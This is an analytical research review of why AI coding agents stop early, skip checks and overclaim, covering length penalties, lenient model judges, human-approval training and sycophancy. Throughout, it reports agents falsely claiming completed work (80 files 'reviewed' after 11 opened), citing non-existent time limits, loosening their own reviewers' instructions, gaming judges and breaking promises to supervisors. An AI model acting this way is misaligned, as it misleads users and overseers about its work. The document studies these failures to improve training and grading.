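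Evidence that token limits change a model's behaviour comes from mathematics. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 40% of its answers. Accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because the model finished more of its answers in time. Accuracy among finished answers fell sharply, perhaps partly because the model began finishing harder problems. When the researchers left truncated answers out of training, accuracy among finished answers kept rising, but the model hit the limit more often and its overall accuracy fell.

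These reports measure reward, accuracy and length, so they show that models adapt to a limit but not whether coding agents adapt by checking less.

### Can a short limit leave a habit?

The closest test of this uses web agents. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on website tasks with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps, then tested it with a limit of 30. The tasks needed about six steps on average. The agent trained with the 5-step limit improved quickly, then got worse. In testing, it often stopped too early, even though it had room for 25 more steps.

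The decline did not require a length penalty, because the method trained the agent to imitate its own successful runs, and no run that needed more than five steps could succeed. Shen and colleagues point out that the short limit also produced less training data, which could account for some of the decline.

A longer limit alone did not solve the problem. In a larger experiment, the untrained model completed 55.8% of tasks. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, but training with a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2% because the agent explored aimlessly. The best result, 64.8%, came from starting at 10 steps and raising the limit to 30 during training. Under the fixed 10-step limit, the agent's runs got shorter throughout training.

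The result may be weaker for coding agents. Shen and colleagues' method discarded failed runs, so it never penalized an agent for stopping too soon and failing. Training that compares passing and failing rollouts does penalize this, provided the tests cover what the agent left out. Training with rising limits also did not stop the web agent from dismissing evidence. When asked for a code repository created in 2022, it found one from 2021, noted that the repository did not meet the criteria and submitted it anyway.

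Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw something similar in coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 200,000-token context window, often declared a large task finished just before the window filled up. In Opus 4.6, which had a million-token window, early stopping tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Greenblatt suggested that training had included a length penalty, or software that cut runs off when the window was full.

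The later stopping point suggests that window size matters, or that the model was trained with longer runs. Opus 4.6 stops with roughly 30 to 50% of its window free, so the window limit itself isn't forcing it to stop. But the two models differ in training as well as window size, Greenblatt's work changed at about the same time, and the figures are his rough impressions.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about checking. They trained an agent only to judge programs and find inputs that break the faulty ones. With a length penalty applied at every step, the agent's median response first fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, at which point it broke 62.3% of faulty programs. As training continued, the median fell to 12,900 tokens, the number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the success rate fell to 59.1%.

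Some shortening was therefore harmless or useful, partly because fewer runs timed out. The later decline is small and comes from a single run, so the penalty may not have caused it. Without length control, the share of runs that the software aborted rose from 13.6% to 26.6% in 50 steps.

Shorter runs are poor evidence of worse checking. In *FrogNano*, Kim and colleagues introduced a length penalty in the third of five rounds of training. Tool calls then fell from 52.2 to 38.6 per rollout, and the shell's share of them fell from 81.9% to 66.1%. The agent ran its tests through the shell, so some of the missing calls may have been tests. But the final model still did some verification in 94.3% of its SWE-bench Verified runs, up from 53.4% for the untrained model. Mehta and colleagues' agent also took fewer steps after training while checking better.

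Checking can also fall for reasons other than pressure on length. In another of Deng and colleagues' runs, the reward depended only on whether the agent's verdict was right, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. The agent could earn most of the reward by calling every program faulty, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to below one.

Agents could therefore plausibly learn a habit of cutting checks short from limits during training, and such a habit explains unused time much better than a limit the agent actually reaches. But the experiment that shows this habit most clearly used web agents, and none of these studies trained the same coding agent under different limits and then measured how well it checked its work.

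### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that its work had got worse. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, audited nearly 7,000 sessions and concluded that the agent cut its reasoning short and chose the easiest or fastest actions over the best ones.

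Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes:

| Change | In force in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
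| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in the final reply | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic had also tested the instruction on length for several weeks and seen no sign of harm. After the complaints, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

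This is a rough natural experiment, because Anthropic changed the software around the models and says the API was unaffected. Changes to settings can therefore make a coding agent's work worse without any new training, and reversing them can undo the harm.

This is weaker evidence about checking, because Anthropic measured the overall quality of the work and did not report how often the agent tested its code. The first two changes also overlapped for nearly two weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. The instruction to be concise has been blamed for more than it could have caused. It was in force for four days in mid-April, and Anthropic was already investigating complaints in early March.

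These settings can't explain the more persistent faults. Greenblatt found early stopping most severe in Opus 4.5, which the settings did not affect. In November, seven months after the last reversal, Zeng and colleagues reported that agents stopped with ample time left.

The episode does not rule out a separate effect from training. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that developers train models to be concise because long responses are expensive, and that pushing this too far makes models do less than users asked. Anthropic confirms that it used both training and prompting to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but does not report measuring how that training affected the model's work.

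In *PhysCodeGym*, agents working under a fixed budget completed more tasks and got the best overall results at low effort, but at maximum effort they did better work on the tasks they completed. An agent that reasons at length can use up the budget it needs to finish.

### How to leave room for a final check

Penalising length only in successful rollouts means an agent is not penalised for exploring at length and failing. A final check still adds to the penalty when the rollout succeeds, as in the worked example, where the penalty applied only to successes.

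Deng and colleagues added further conditions, penalizing a rollout by 0.6 only if it scored at least 0.9, if at least a quarter of its group shared the top score, and if it was longer than three-quarters of the top-scoring rollouts. A check therefore draws no penalty unless it makes the rollout unusually long for its group. But the length threshold depends on the group, so as the agent learns to write shorter responses, a check of the same length becomes more likely to push a rollout over it. They also switched the penalty on and off in phases, so longer attempts were penalized only some of the time.

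A length penalty can also apply to each turn separately. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalises long responses within a turn and applies the full penalty to those over 2,048 tokens. An extra test run in its own short turn therefore incurs no length penalty. However, the same recipe also penalises certain command errors. If those included failed tests, the agent would have a reason to avoid tests that might fail.

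Raising training limits gradually has the best experimental support, though only from web agents. Cursor instead has the agent summarise its work when its context fills up and then continue, so a full context no longer ends the run. The final reward applies to the whole run, including the summaries. If Greenblatt is right that agents learned to stop before the window filled, this training should weaken the habit.

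A harness could also show the agent how many steps or tokens it has left, or reserve some for a final check. In the search-agent experiments, Liu and colleagues showed the agent its remaining tool calls after each step, and accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6% on one set of questions. They also built a fuller system with a separate step that checked each proposed answer against the question and decided whether to keep searching. Removing that step lowered accuracy from 18.7% to 15.4% on the same set, and by 1.0 to 1.4 points on two others.

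Coding agents may respond less well to such information. The agents in Multi-step SWE could see a timer and still stopped early. Greenblatt found that agents used a stated budget as an excuse to stop, and sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. He had more success with a required checklist and a separate reviewer, although agents sometimes declared the checklist complete when it was not.

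Reserving some steps and tokens for a test after the last edit would at least put the check where it seems to matter. Kim and colleagues compared passing and failing rollouts of the same task and found that the passing ones were 8.1 percentage points more likely to include such a test. The difference may not be causal, since an agent whose work is going well has more opportunity to run one. The reserve would probably help the minority of agents that run into a limit, but do little for those that stop with an hour left.

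## Do lenient model judges teach agents to look finished?

An agent that stops with an hour left may have learned in training that unfinished work passes its grader. Such work passes a test suite that doesn't cover the missing requirement. It may also pass a model judge because the agent's report is convincing, and an agent trained on that judge's scores could learn to write more convincing reports instead of running better tests.

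Developers use judges for work that tests cannot score well. A web page can load without errors and still look wrong, and a large program built from a short specification has more behaviours than anyone has written tests for. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team at Alibaba argues that every kind of grader has a weakness. Tests and judges are both practical at training scale. Tests are fairly hard to game but cover little of what the user wants, while judges cover more but can be exploited by a strong agent. Expert reviewers cover what the user wants and are hard to game, but they cannot work at that scale. The team tried four sources of reward for coding agents: test suites for repairs, judges for web pages, user reactions for everyday work, and an evaluating agent for whole programs.

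### When a better report pays more than a test

Suppose a judge gives 1 for work it accepts and 0 for work it rejects. Let q be the chance that the work is right, t the chance that the judge accepts right work, and a the false-acceptance rate, meaning the chance that it accepts wrong work. The expected reward is

q·t + (1 − q)·a

A check that raises q by Δq adds Δq·(t − a), because the judge would have accepted some of the repaired drafts anyway. A more persuasive report that raises the false-acceptance rate by Δa adds (1 − q)·Δa. The report therefore pays more than the check when

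(1 − q)·Δa > Δq·(t − a)

The check in the earlier example raised the chance of correct work from 70% to 74.6%. With t = 0.95 (all these values are illustrative), its worth depends heavily on the judge:

| False-acceptance rate | Reward gained from the check | Rise in false acceptance that would gain as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.041 | 14 percentage points |
| 40% | 0.025 | 8 percentage points |
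| 70% | 0.012 | 4 percentage points |

If polishing the report raises the share of wrong drafts the judge accepts from 40% to 50%, it adds 0.030 to the expected reward, slightly more than the check does, and probably uses fewer tokens. Polishing has a larger advantage on hard tasks. If only 30% of drafts are right and the agent can repair only a quarter of the defects it finds, the check adds 0.035 and polishing adds 0.070.

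Honest reporting can cancel most of the reward an agent gains from checking its work. In the 70% example, the check exposes defects in 12 of 100 drafts, and the agent repairs six. Suppose it honestly reports the defects in the other six, and the judge accepts those six 10% of the time instead of 40%. That lowers the expected reward by 0.018, so the gain from checking falls from 0.025 to 0.007. With a false-acceptance rate of 50%, checking and reporting honestly would slightly lower the expected reward overall.

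An agent that runs the same check but leaves the six defects out of its report keeps the full 0.025. A lenient judge therefore rewards misleading reports more directly than it discourages tests. It removes the incentive to check only if the agent tends to report what it finds.

Leniency that applies equally to all work may do no harm. Training compares rollouts of the same task, so adding ten points to every score changes no advantage. When the Qwen team gave its web-page judges a stricter prompt, scores fell but the ranking of eight models stayed the same. The damage comes from leniency that depends on presentation. (A judge that only accepts or rejects is different, because one that accepts nearly everything leaves few groups with anything to compare.)

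Finely graded scores cause a related problem. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many reward models, which are trained to output a score, rate equally good answers differently. When all eight rollouts are equally good, the update can reinforce only those differences. Sorting the scores into a few levels led to less gaming of the reward and better models.

### What the judge can see

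A judge that reads only the final report cannot notice a check the agent never ran. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, 80.4% of the reports from runs with unread files either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Telling these reviews from complete ones required the record of tool calls. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

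Showing the judge the code as well as the result doesn't solve the problem. One kind of judge that the Qwen team used in training saw fixed screenshots of a web page along with its source code. The agent learned to write ever longer styling and scripting code, which raised its score without a matching improvement in the pages.

The team then built a judge that tests the page in a browser. A model first writes a complete list of clicks, scrolls and form entries to exercise the requested features. The browser carries them out and records what happens, and the judge scores the recording and the code against a checklist. Agents trained with this judge got higher test scores, and their code length stayed stable. This is good evidence that an agent learns to exploit whatever its judge fails to observe. But the agents exploited the earlier judge by padding their code, and the team did not measure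 whether agents tested their pages more or less.

A judge can also read the agent's whole run without executing anything. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) trained judges of this kind to predict whether a patch would pass its tests. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but when given one correct run and one incorrect run, the first scored the correct one higher 76% of the time and the second only 67%. The second judge's scores were also nearly three times as far from the actual success rates. An agent trained with the first judge improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

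A fuller comparison started from one small open model and changed the source of the reward:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and a good judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Good judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Poor judge only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

On these benchmarks, the good judge was about as useful as the tests, so training on a judge's scores does not have to produce a worse agent. The poor judge did serious damage, but it wasn't simply lenient, because it scored some correct runs low as well as some incorrect runs high. The comparison measures how many tasks the agents solved, not how they checked their work.

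### Scoring the whole run or each step

A judge that reads every command may still give the whole run a single score. The agent's careful test and its misleading closing message then receive the same credit, as they would with a final test suite. A judge that scores each step could reward the test and penalise the message but, like any bonus for running tests, it could also reward steps that only look like checking.

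The Qwen team combined a final test suite with a monitor that read the full record of each rollout. When the monitor found a suspicious step, such as looking up the published fix, training applied a token-level penalty. Across three benchmarks, the average share of tasks the agent solved with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor defined both measures, so a task solved with a shortcut it missed counts as solved without one.

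If an agent looks up a fix, the record clearly shows it. The record also shows a narrow test, but a judge can't recognise it as narrow without knowing what it should have covered. False claims are easier to catch than narrow tests, since a judge can compare "I ran the integration tests" with the list of commands the agent ran.

### Judges that check superficially

A judge that can run code may not do so. To evaluate whole programs, the Qwen team used an agent that turned the specification into a checklist, inspected the program and gave it an overall score. At first, this evaluator often read the code without running anything. After the team told it to run tests, it mostly tested individual functions and gave inflated scores to programs that failed as a whole. It also sometimes repaired the program before scoring it, relied on existing tests, or explained away a failed test. Coding agents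 show much the same faults when they check their own work.

Better instructions improved the evaluator's accuracy up to a point. The team had the evaluator choose the best of up to four programs for each task, and checked its choice against the results of the original project's tests. Over four versions of the prompt, the share of correct choices rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with many more rules lowered it to 59.6%. With the best prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4%.

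Even this judge accepted a lot of faulty work. The prompt defined a score of 8 or more as passing, and the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 scored that highly averaged only 0.615 on the original tests. The false-acceptance rate is hard to work out from this average, because some of those tests may have required details that the specification left out.

A fallible judge can still be useful for choosing training data. A small model trained to imitate 9,139 attempts that the judge had passed scored 23.5 on a benchmark of whole programs. Training on the same number of randomly chosen attempts gave 21.6, although training on all 19,050 available attempts gave 24.8. But the judge selected attempts only once, so the model producing them had no chance to learn what it would accept, whereas reinforcement learning gives an agent that chance at every step.

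### Did fallible graders cause the false claims?

OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed actions it had not taken or said it had finished tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions this behaviour while discussing how deception arises, and says reinforcement learning can teach a model to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. It also names deceptive text in the original training data as a possible source. The explanation carries some weight because OpenAI knows how it trained o3, but the system card does not specify whether the graders were model judges or measure how much they contributed to the behaviour.

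For the next model, gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI created tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting it. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that the agent didn't have. In others, the tools returned errors or the user's request lacked something essential, such as an image. Because the developer knows these tasks can't be completed, even a simple judge can identify a claim of complete success as false.

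The new model deceived less often in all three of these tests:

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the impossible tasks. The tests also closely resemble the training. Later OpenAI models still gave misleading reports in the file reviews, so the remedy was at best partial.

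Impossible tasks also teach agents to report honestly more directly than they teach them to check their work. A broken tool returns an error whether or not the agent looks for one, while a wrong float size stays hidden until the agent runs a suitable test. To reward agents for looking for faults as well as admitting them, a developer would need tasks with hidden but discoverable faults.

In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that he expected the main cause of overselling and early stopping to be poor incentives in how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. Part of his argument is that the agents tended to skip the trickier parts, where a failure would be obvious if they tried, and then give long lists of what they had done. He guesses that training rewarded them for leaving out such parts without saying so.

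He also saw some of the AI reviewers he had set up accept work that hadn't achieved what the report claimed, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that cheated sometimes accomplished less, but their work looked better to the reviewer. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review more lenient.

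Greenblatt found that agents tended to avoid testing a whole program from end to end, even when he asked for it, and instead used narrow unit tests that were likely to pass. He suspects that failed tests were associated with low rewards in training, especially where a test might fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. A judge that lowered its score after seeing any failed test, even if the agent later fixed the problem, would create an incentive to avoid tests that might fail.

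Greenblatt is describing one user's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He says he is guessing at causes and often can't tell whether a failure comes from bad incentives or lack of skill. Poor judgement about software testing could also explain the missing end-to-end tests. He isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers fixed the rewards in their current training tasks. Confident reports fooled his reviewers, which shows that such reports can mislead a judge, but he was using agents that had already been trained and could not see which judges were used in their training.

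### Do models learn what graders reward?

A model could learn particular tricks and also become more responsive to its grader in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, teaching one that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders want honesty, and teaching the other the reverse.

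In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

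The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar change. The researchers also gave the models conflicting beliefs about coding style, such as whether the grader or the users preferred double quotes. Across 14 evaluations, the grader's preference had more influence later in training. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later version had not simply become more responsive to everything it had read.

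Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the versions they tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. They measured honesty and style, but not how well the models checked their work. Greater sensitivity to the grader could even improve checking if the model believed that the grader read its test record, but with a lenient judge it would favour a polished report. The results make it more plausible that a judge's weaknesses affect how an agent behaves elsewhere, but they don't show that a judge caused any weak test.

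None of these studies trained the same agent with judges that differed only in how often they accepted wrong work, then counted the planted defects that the agent's own tests exposed. Shum and colleagues came closest, but their judges differed in several ways, and the study measured only the solve rate. Model judges also can't be the whole explanation, because Mohsin and colleagues used none and rewarded their agent only for passing tests, yet it still gave unreliable verdicts.

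### How to make a judge harder to impress

A judge should run the work where it can, because running it exposes faults that are not obvious from the report or the code. This costs more, and the Qwen team considered a fully autonomous judge for web pages too expensive and error-prone, so its interactive judge plans all its actions in advance. A cheaper judge for coding agents might start the program, try the main feature and run a few cases that the agent did not choose.

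The judge should also read the record of commands and their output, preferably before it reads the agent's report. A program can do part of this work. Smyth and colleagues used tool records to find which files had entered the agent's context, then had a model compare that result with the report. A judge in training could receive a similar list of the tests the agent ran and which ones failed. The judge should not deduct points for a test failure that the agent went on to fix, since that would punish the agent for a useful check.

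Reviewers with more evidence still make mistakes. Greenblatt estimates that prompts and reviewers tailored to his own tasks solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. He also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less well when the agents had been working to satisfy periodic reviews. Those agents weren't trained on the reviewers' scores, and such training would presumably make the effect stronger.

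Developers should therefore test a judge before training with it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on 40 sampled medical answers. The stronger models may share the candidates' blind spots, so planted bugs would make a better reference for code. To measure the effect of presentation, a developer could pair faulty programs with either plain or polished reports. With the 40% judge from the earlier example, the polished report earns the agent as much expected reward as the check if it raises false acceptance by about 8 percentage points. With about 280 programs for each type of report, a difference of that size would be twice its standard error.

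One audit before training is not enough, because the agent keeps changing and may find weaknesses that earlier agents never exploited. The Qwen team therefore regularly sampled new rollouts, especially ones that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts in them, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor before the next round of training.

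## Do agents declare success because people reward it?

Human raters can be as easy to impress as a lenient model judge, because they often see an agent's report and a working demonstration but not the tests the agent left out.

An agent that learned from people's scores to declare success would show a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear even against the evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines a model as sycophantic if its answer changes when someone adds pressure but no evidence, or if its answer stays the same when the evidence changes.

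A user can put pressure on a coding agent to please them, for example by writing that the release is tonight and the fix had better work. The pressure can also come from training. An agent that has learned from ratings to announce success may do so for every user, even when the request is neutral. It would then meet the requirement about pressure but break the one about evidence.

### How a wish for good news could discourage checking

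Rewarding agents for user approval could reduce checking as well as distort reports. If a user will believe a report of success anyway, a check can't increase their approval, but it can reduce it if it finds a failure that the agent then reports.

Suppose a rater gives 1 to a report of success and a lower score, s, to a candid report that a defect remains. The rater notices an undisclosed defect with probability v and then gives 0. As before, q is the chance of a correct draft, d of exposing a defect and f of repairing it. If the agent reports whatever it finds, checking changes its average score by

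gain = (1 − q) · d · [v − (1 − f)(1 − s)]

This leaves out the effort of checking and the small risk of breaking good work. If raters never notice hidden defects, v is zero and checking lowers the score, unless the agent can repair everything it finds or raters score candour as highly as success. With the earlier values (q = 0.7, d = 0.4, f = 0.5) and s = 0.4, checking raises the score only if raters notice more than 30% of hidden defects. If they notice 10%, checking lowers the score by 0.024, and if they notice 60%, it raises the score by 0.036.

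Approval, like a lenient judge, discourages checking mainly in agents that report what they find. Raising s to 0.8 lowers the threshold from 30% to 10%, which is the theoretical argument for rewarding candid reports.

### What training on human approval teaches

Early evidence of sycophancy came from chat assistants. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that assistants trained on human feedback often agreed with a user's stated view, endorsed weak arguments and gave up correct answers when the user objected. The training data comes from people's preferences, which can reward this behaviour. Aditya Singhal of Amazon told Nolan that raters tended to favour longer answers, which looked more thorough.

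Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes mistakes harder for people to catch. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually trains a model on automatic predictions of human ratings. In their programming task, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they designed a reward that imitated a hurried rater. Students in a pilot study had judged each program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

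Ten students then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of wrong programs the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students were just as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

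Students wrote three to five tests for a program, and some of the trained model's wrong programs passed them all, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, its programs became more correct and misled people far less often.

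Nobody rated programs during the programming run, though this result is often cited as evidence that human approval corrupts models. The reward came from a narrow test suite, and using a full one largely fixed the problem, so the result supports the explanation based on final tests at least as well as the one based on human approval.

The study's question-answering task is better evidence about rewarding approval, because one of its reward models was trained on preferences that users expressed on the website Chatbot Arena. After a language model was trained with that reward model, evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. Models trained for this task also fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers. However, the models in both tasks wrote a single answer without running anything, so the study shows that such training can make errors more persuasive but doesn't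 show that it makes an agent check less.

Raters who see only part of the work create a more general problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, compare J, the average true value of an agent's runs, with J_obs, the average value that raters infer from what they see. The two are related by

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate a run and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate one. Training on ratings maximises J_obs.

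Suppose this training produces an agent that looks best to raters but is not the best available. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than an agent that is truly best but doesn't look it, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either raters overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or raters underestimate it less, known as overjustification because the agent gives up real value to make its work look good. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one must occur, provided that what raters see depends only on what happened and not on chance.

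In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can discard the error messages. Raters who see no message can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the agent never tried it. If raters aren't suspicious enough, training favours discarding the messages. A coding agent that avoids a test likely to fail leaves a similarly clean log. Overjustification might involve showing raters many easy tests.

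The theorem assumes unlimited rating data and an agent that maximises its ratings perfectly, so it does not show how large either effect would be. Lang and colleagues also left out agents that tell raters what happened, as a coding agent does when it says it has completed a task.

### Agents overclaim without being asked for good news

Nolan reports an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to review and fix. The agent reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11.

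Smyth and colleagues measured this kind of failure with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. Its five tasks were to plan a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service's security, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. The files for each task contained one to four planted defects. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

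The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. A model judge then compared the agent's report with the list of covered files:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed a file and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed a file and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
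| Missed a file and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left a file unread in 67.9% of runs (the last three rows), and 80.4% of those runs produced misleading reports (the last two rows). Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Most missed defects were therefore ones for which the agent had not read all those lines.

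An agent can admit that its checking was incomplete and still miss defects. The candid agents missed the most, partly because candid reports were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

Filling gaps also did not make agents more candid. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required or prohibited delegating work to other agents. Requiring delegation raised the share of runs that covered every file. Among the runs that still missed a file, misleading reports became more common for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models.

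Pressure in the conversation can't be the whole cause of these misleading reports. The prompts were neutral, expressed no view for the agent to echo, and asked it to explain how it had scoped its review. In the main experiment, the three Claude models still gave misleading reports in 73.0% of their incomplete runs. The three GPT-5.6 models did so in 93.6% of theirs, despite OpenAI's earlier training on impossible tasks.

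Smyth and colleagues suggest that raters may have scored admissions of partial work below claims of complete work. They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone preferring reports of success. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did what they reported, nothing in training would have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. They tested neither idea.

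A preference for approval also explains the agents' reports better than it explains why they left files unread. Skipping a file saves effort whether or not the file contains bad news, so a habit learned from length penalties would explain the skipping equally well. The rates apply to demanding reviews, since the researchers found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

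### Does pressure from a user change how much an agent checks?

If pressure makes agents check less, adding it to a task might also shorten their work. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It added a confident but wrong suggestion, such as a mistaken guess about the cause of a bug, to tasks from six benchmarks and left the correct solution and the grader unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and GPT-5.5's on SWE-bench Verified from 80.5% to 64.0%, but the average number of turns barely changed.

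The agents apparently worked about as long but in the wrong direction. They might still have run fewer checks, since a turn can contain either an edit or a test. Running tests gave them some protection. Even when the researchers told them always to follow the wrong suggestion, the agents solved 50.2 to 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, because test results led them to correct themselves.

In simulated customer-service conversations, pressure affected what agents told the user more than what they noticed. Three Gemini models identified the problem with the user's request in their private reasoning in an average of 92.1% of runs, but in 23 to 34% of those runs they never told the user.

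A user who wants a particular result can also bias an agent's choice of evidence. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents reran published analyses with instructions to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the original paper. On findings that did not reproduce, accuracy fell to 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. The instructions practically amounted to a request for this bias, so the fall may reflect obedience more than a wish to please. Even so, counting checks can be misleading, since an agent could run more analyses than usual and keep only the one that agrees with the desired result.

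In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) put pressure on agents that had already finished their work correctly. Someone falsely blamed the work for a later problem, and the agent couldn't access the facts that would settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Across 14 models, agents damaged their correct work in anywhere from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax M2.7). In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a security certificate even though it had recognised that doing so would take a service offline.

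The share of runs in which agents stood by the evidence was 7.05 percentage points lower when they had completed and verified the work in the same session than when they had inherited it with saved evidence. An agent with a fixed habit of declaring success should have defended its work, so abandoning the evidence looks more like deference to whoever is in the conversation. But no available test could have settled the accusation, so the experiment measures whether agents act on a past check, not whether they run a new one.

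Other studies give little reason to think that pressure is the main cause of false reports. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated everyday applications under six kinds of pressure, including users' mistaken premises and limits on queries. Its judge found no misleading reports in the 472 Claude Opus 5 runs it could classify, compared with 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates cover only the tasks with pressure, so they don't measure its effect. But Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs, which involved no pressure. The two studies judge reports differently, but long and tedious work may matter more than what the user seems to want.

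Limits on queries also produced particularly long runs for three models in *AgentDecept*, perhaps because the agents kept retrying. Longer interactions aren't necessarily safer, though, because each extra round gives an agent another chance to give in to pressure as well as to test its answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models more turns and feedback made them more sycophantic, and that accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points under false pressure.

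Urgency seems more likely than a wrong suggestion to make an agent skip a test. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists urgency among the pressures on agents, along with time limits too short for the required checks. One could measure the effect of urgency on coding agents by giving them the same task with neutral, hopeful and urgent wording and counting how many planted defects their own tests expose.

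### Do rewards for candour lead to more checking?

The formula above suggests that scoring candid reports higher could encourage checking, but only if an agent has to look for defects to earn the higher score. If a vague warning that problems may remain earns the same score, the agent can add the warning and skip the check.

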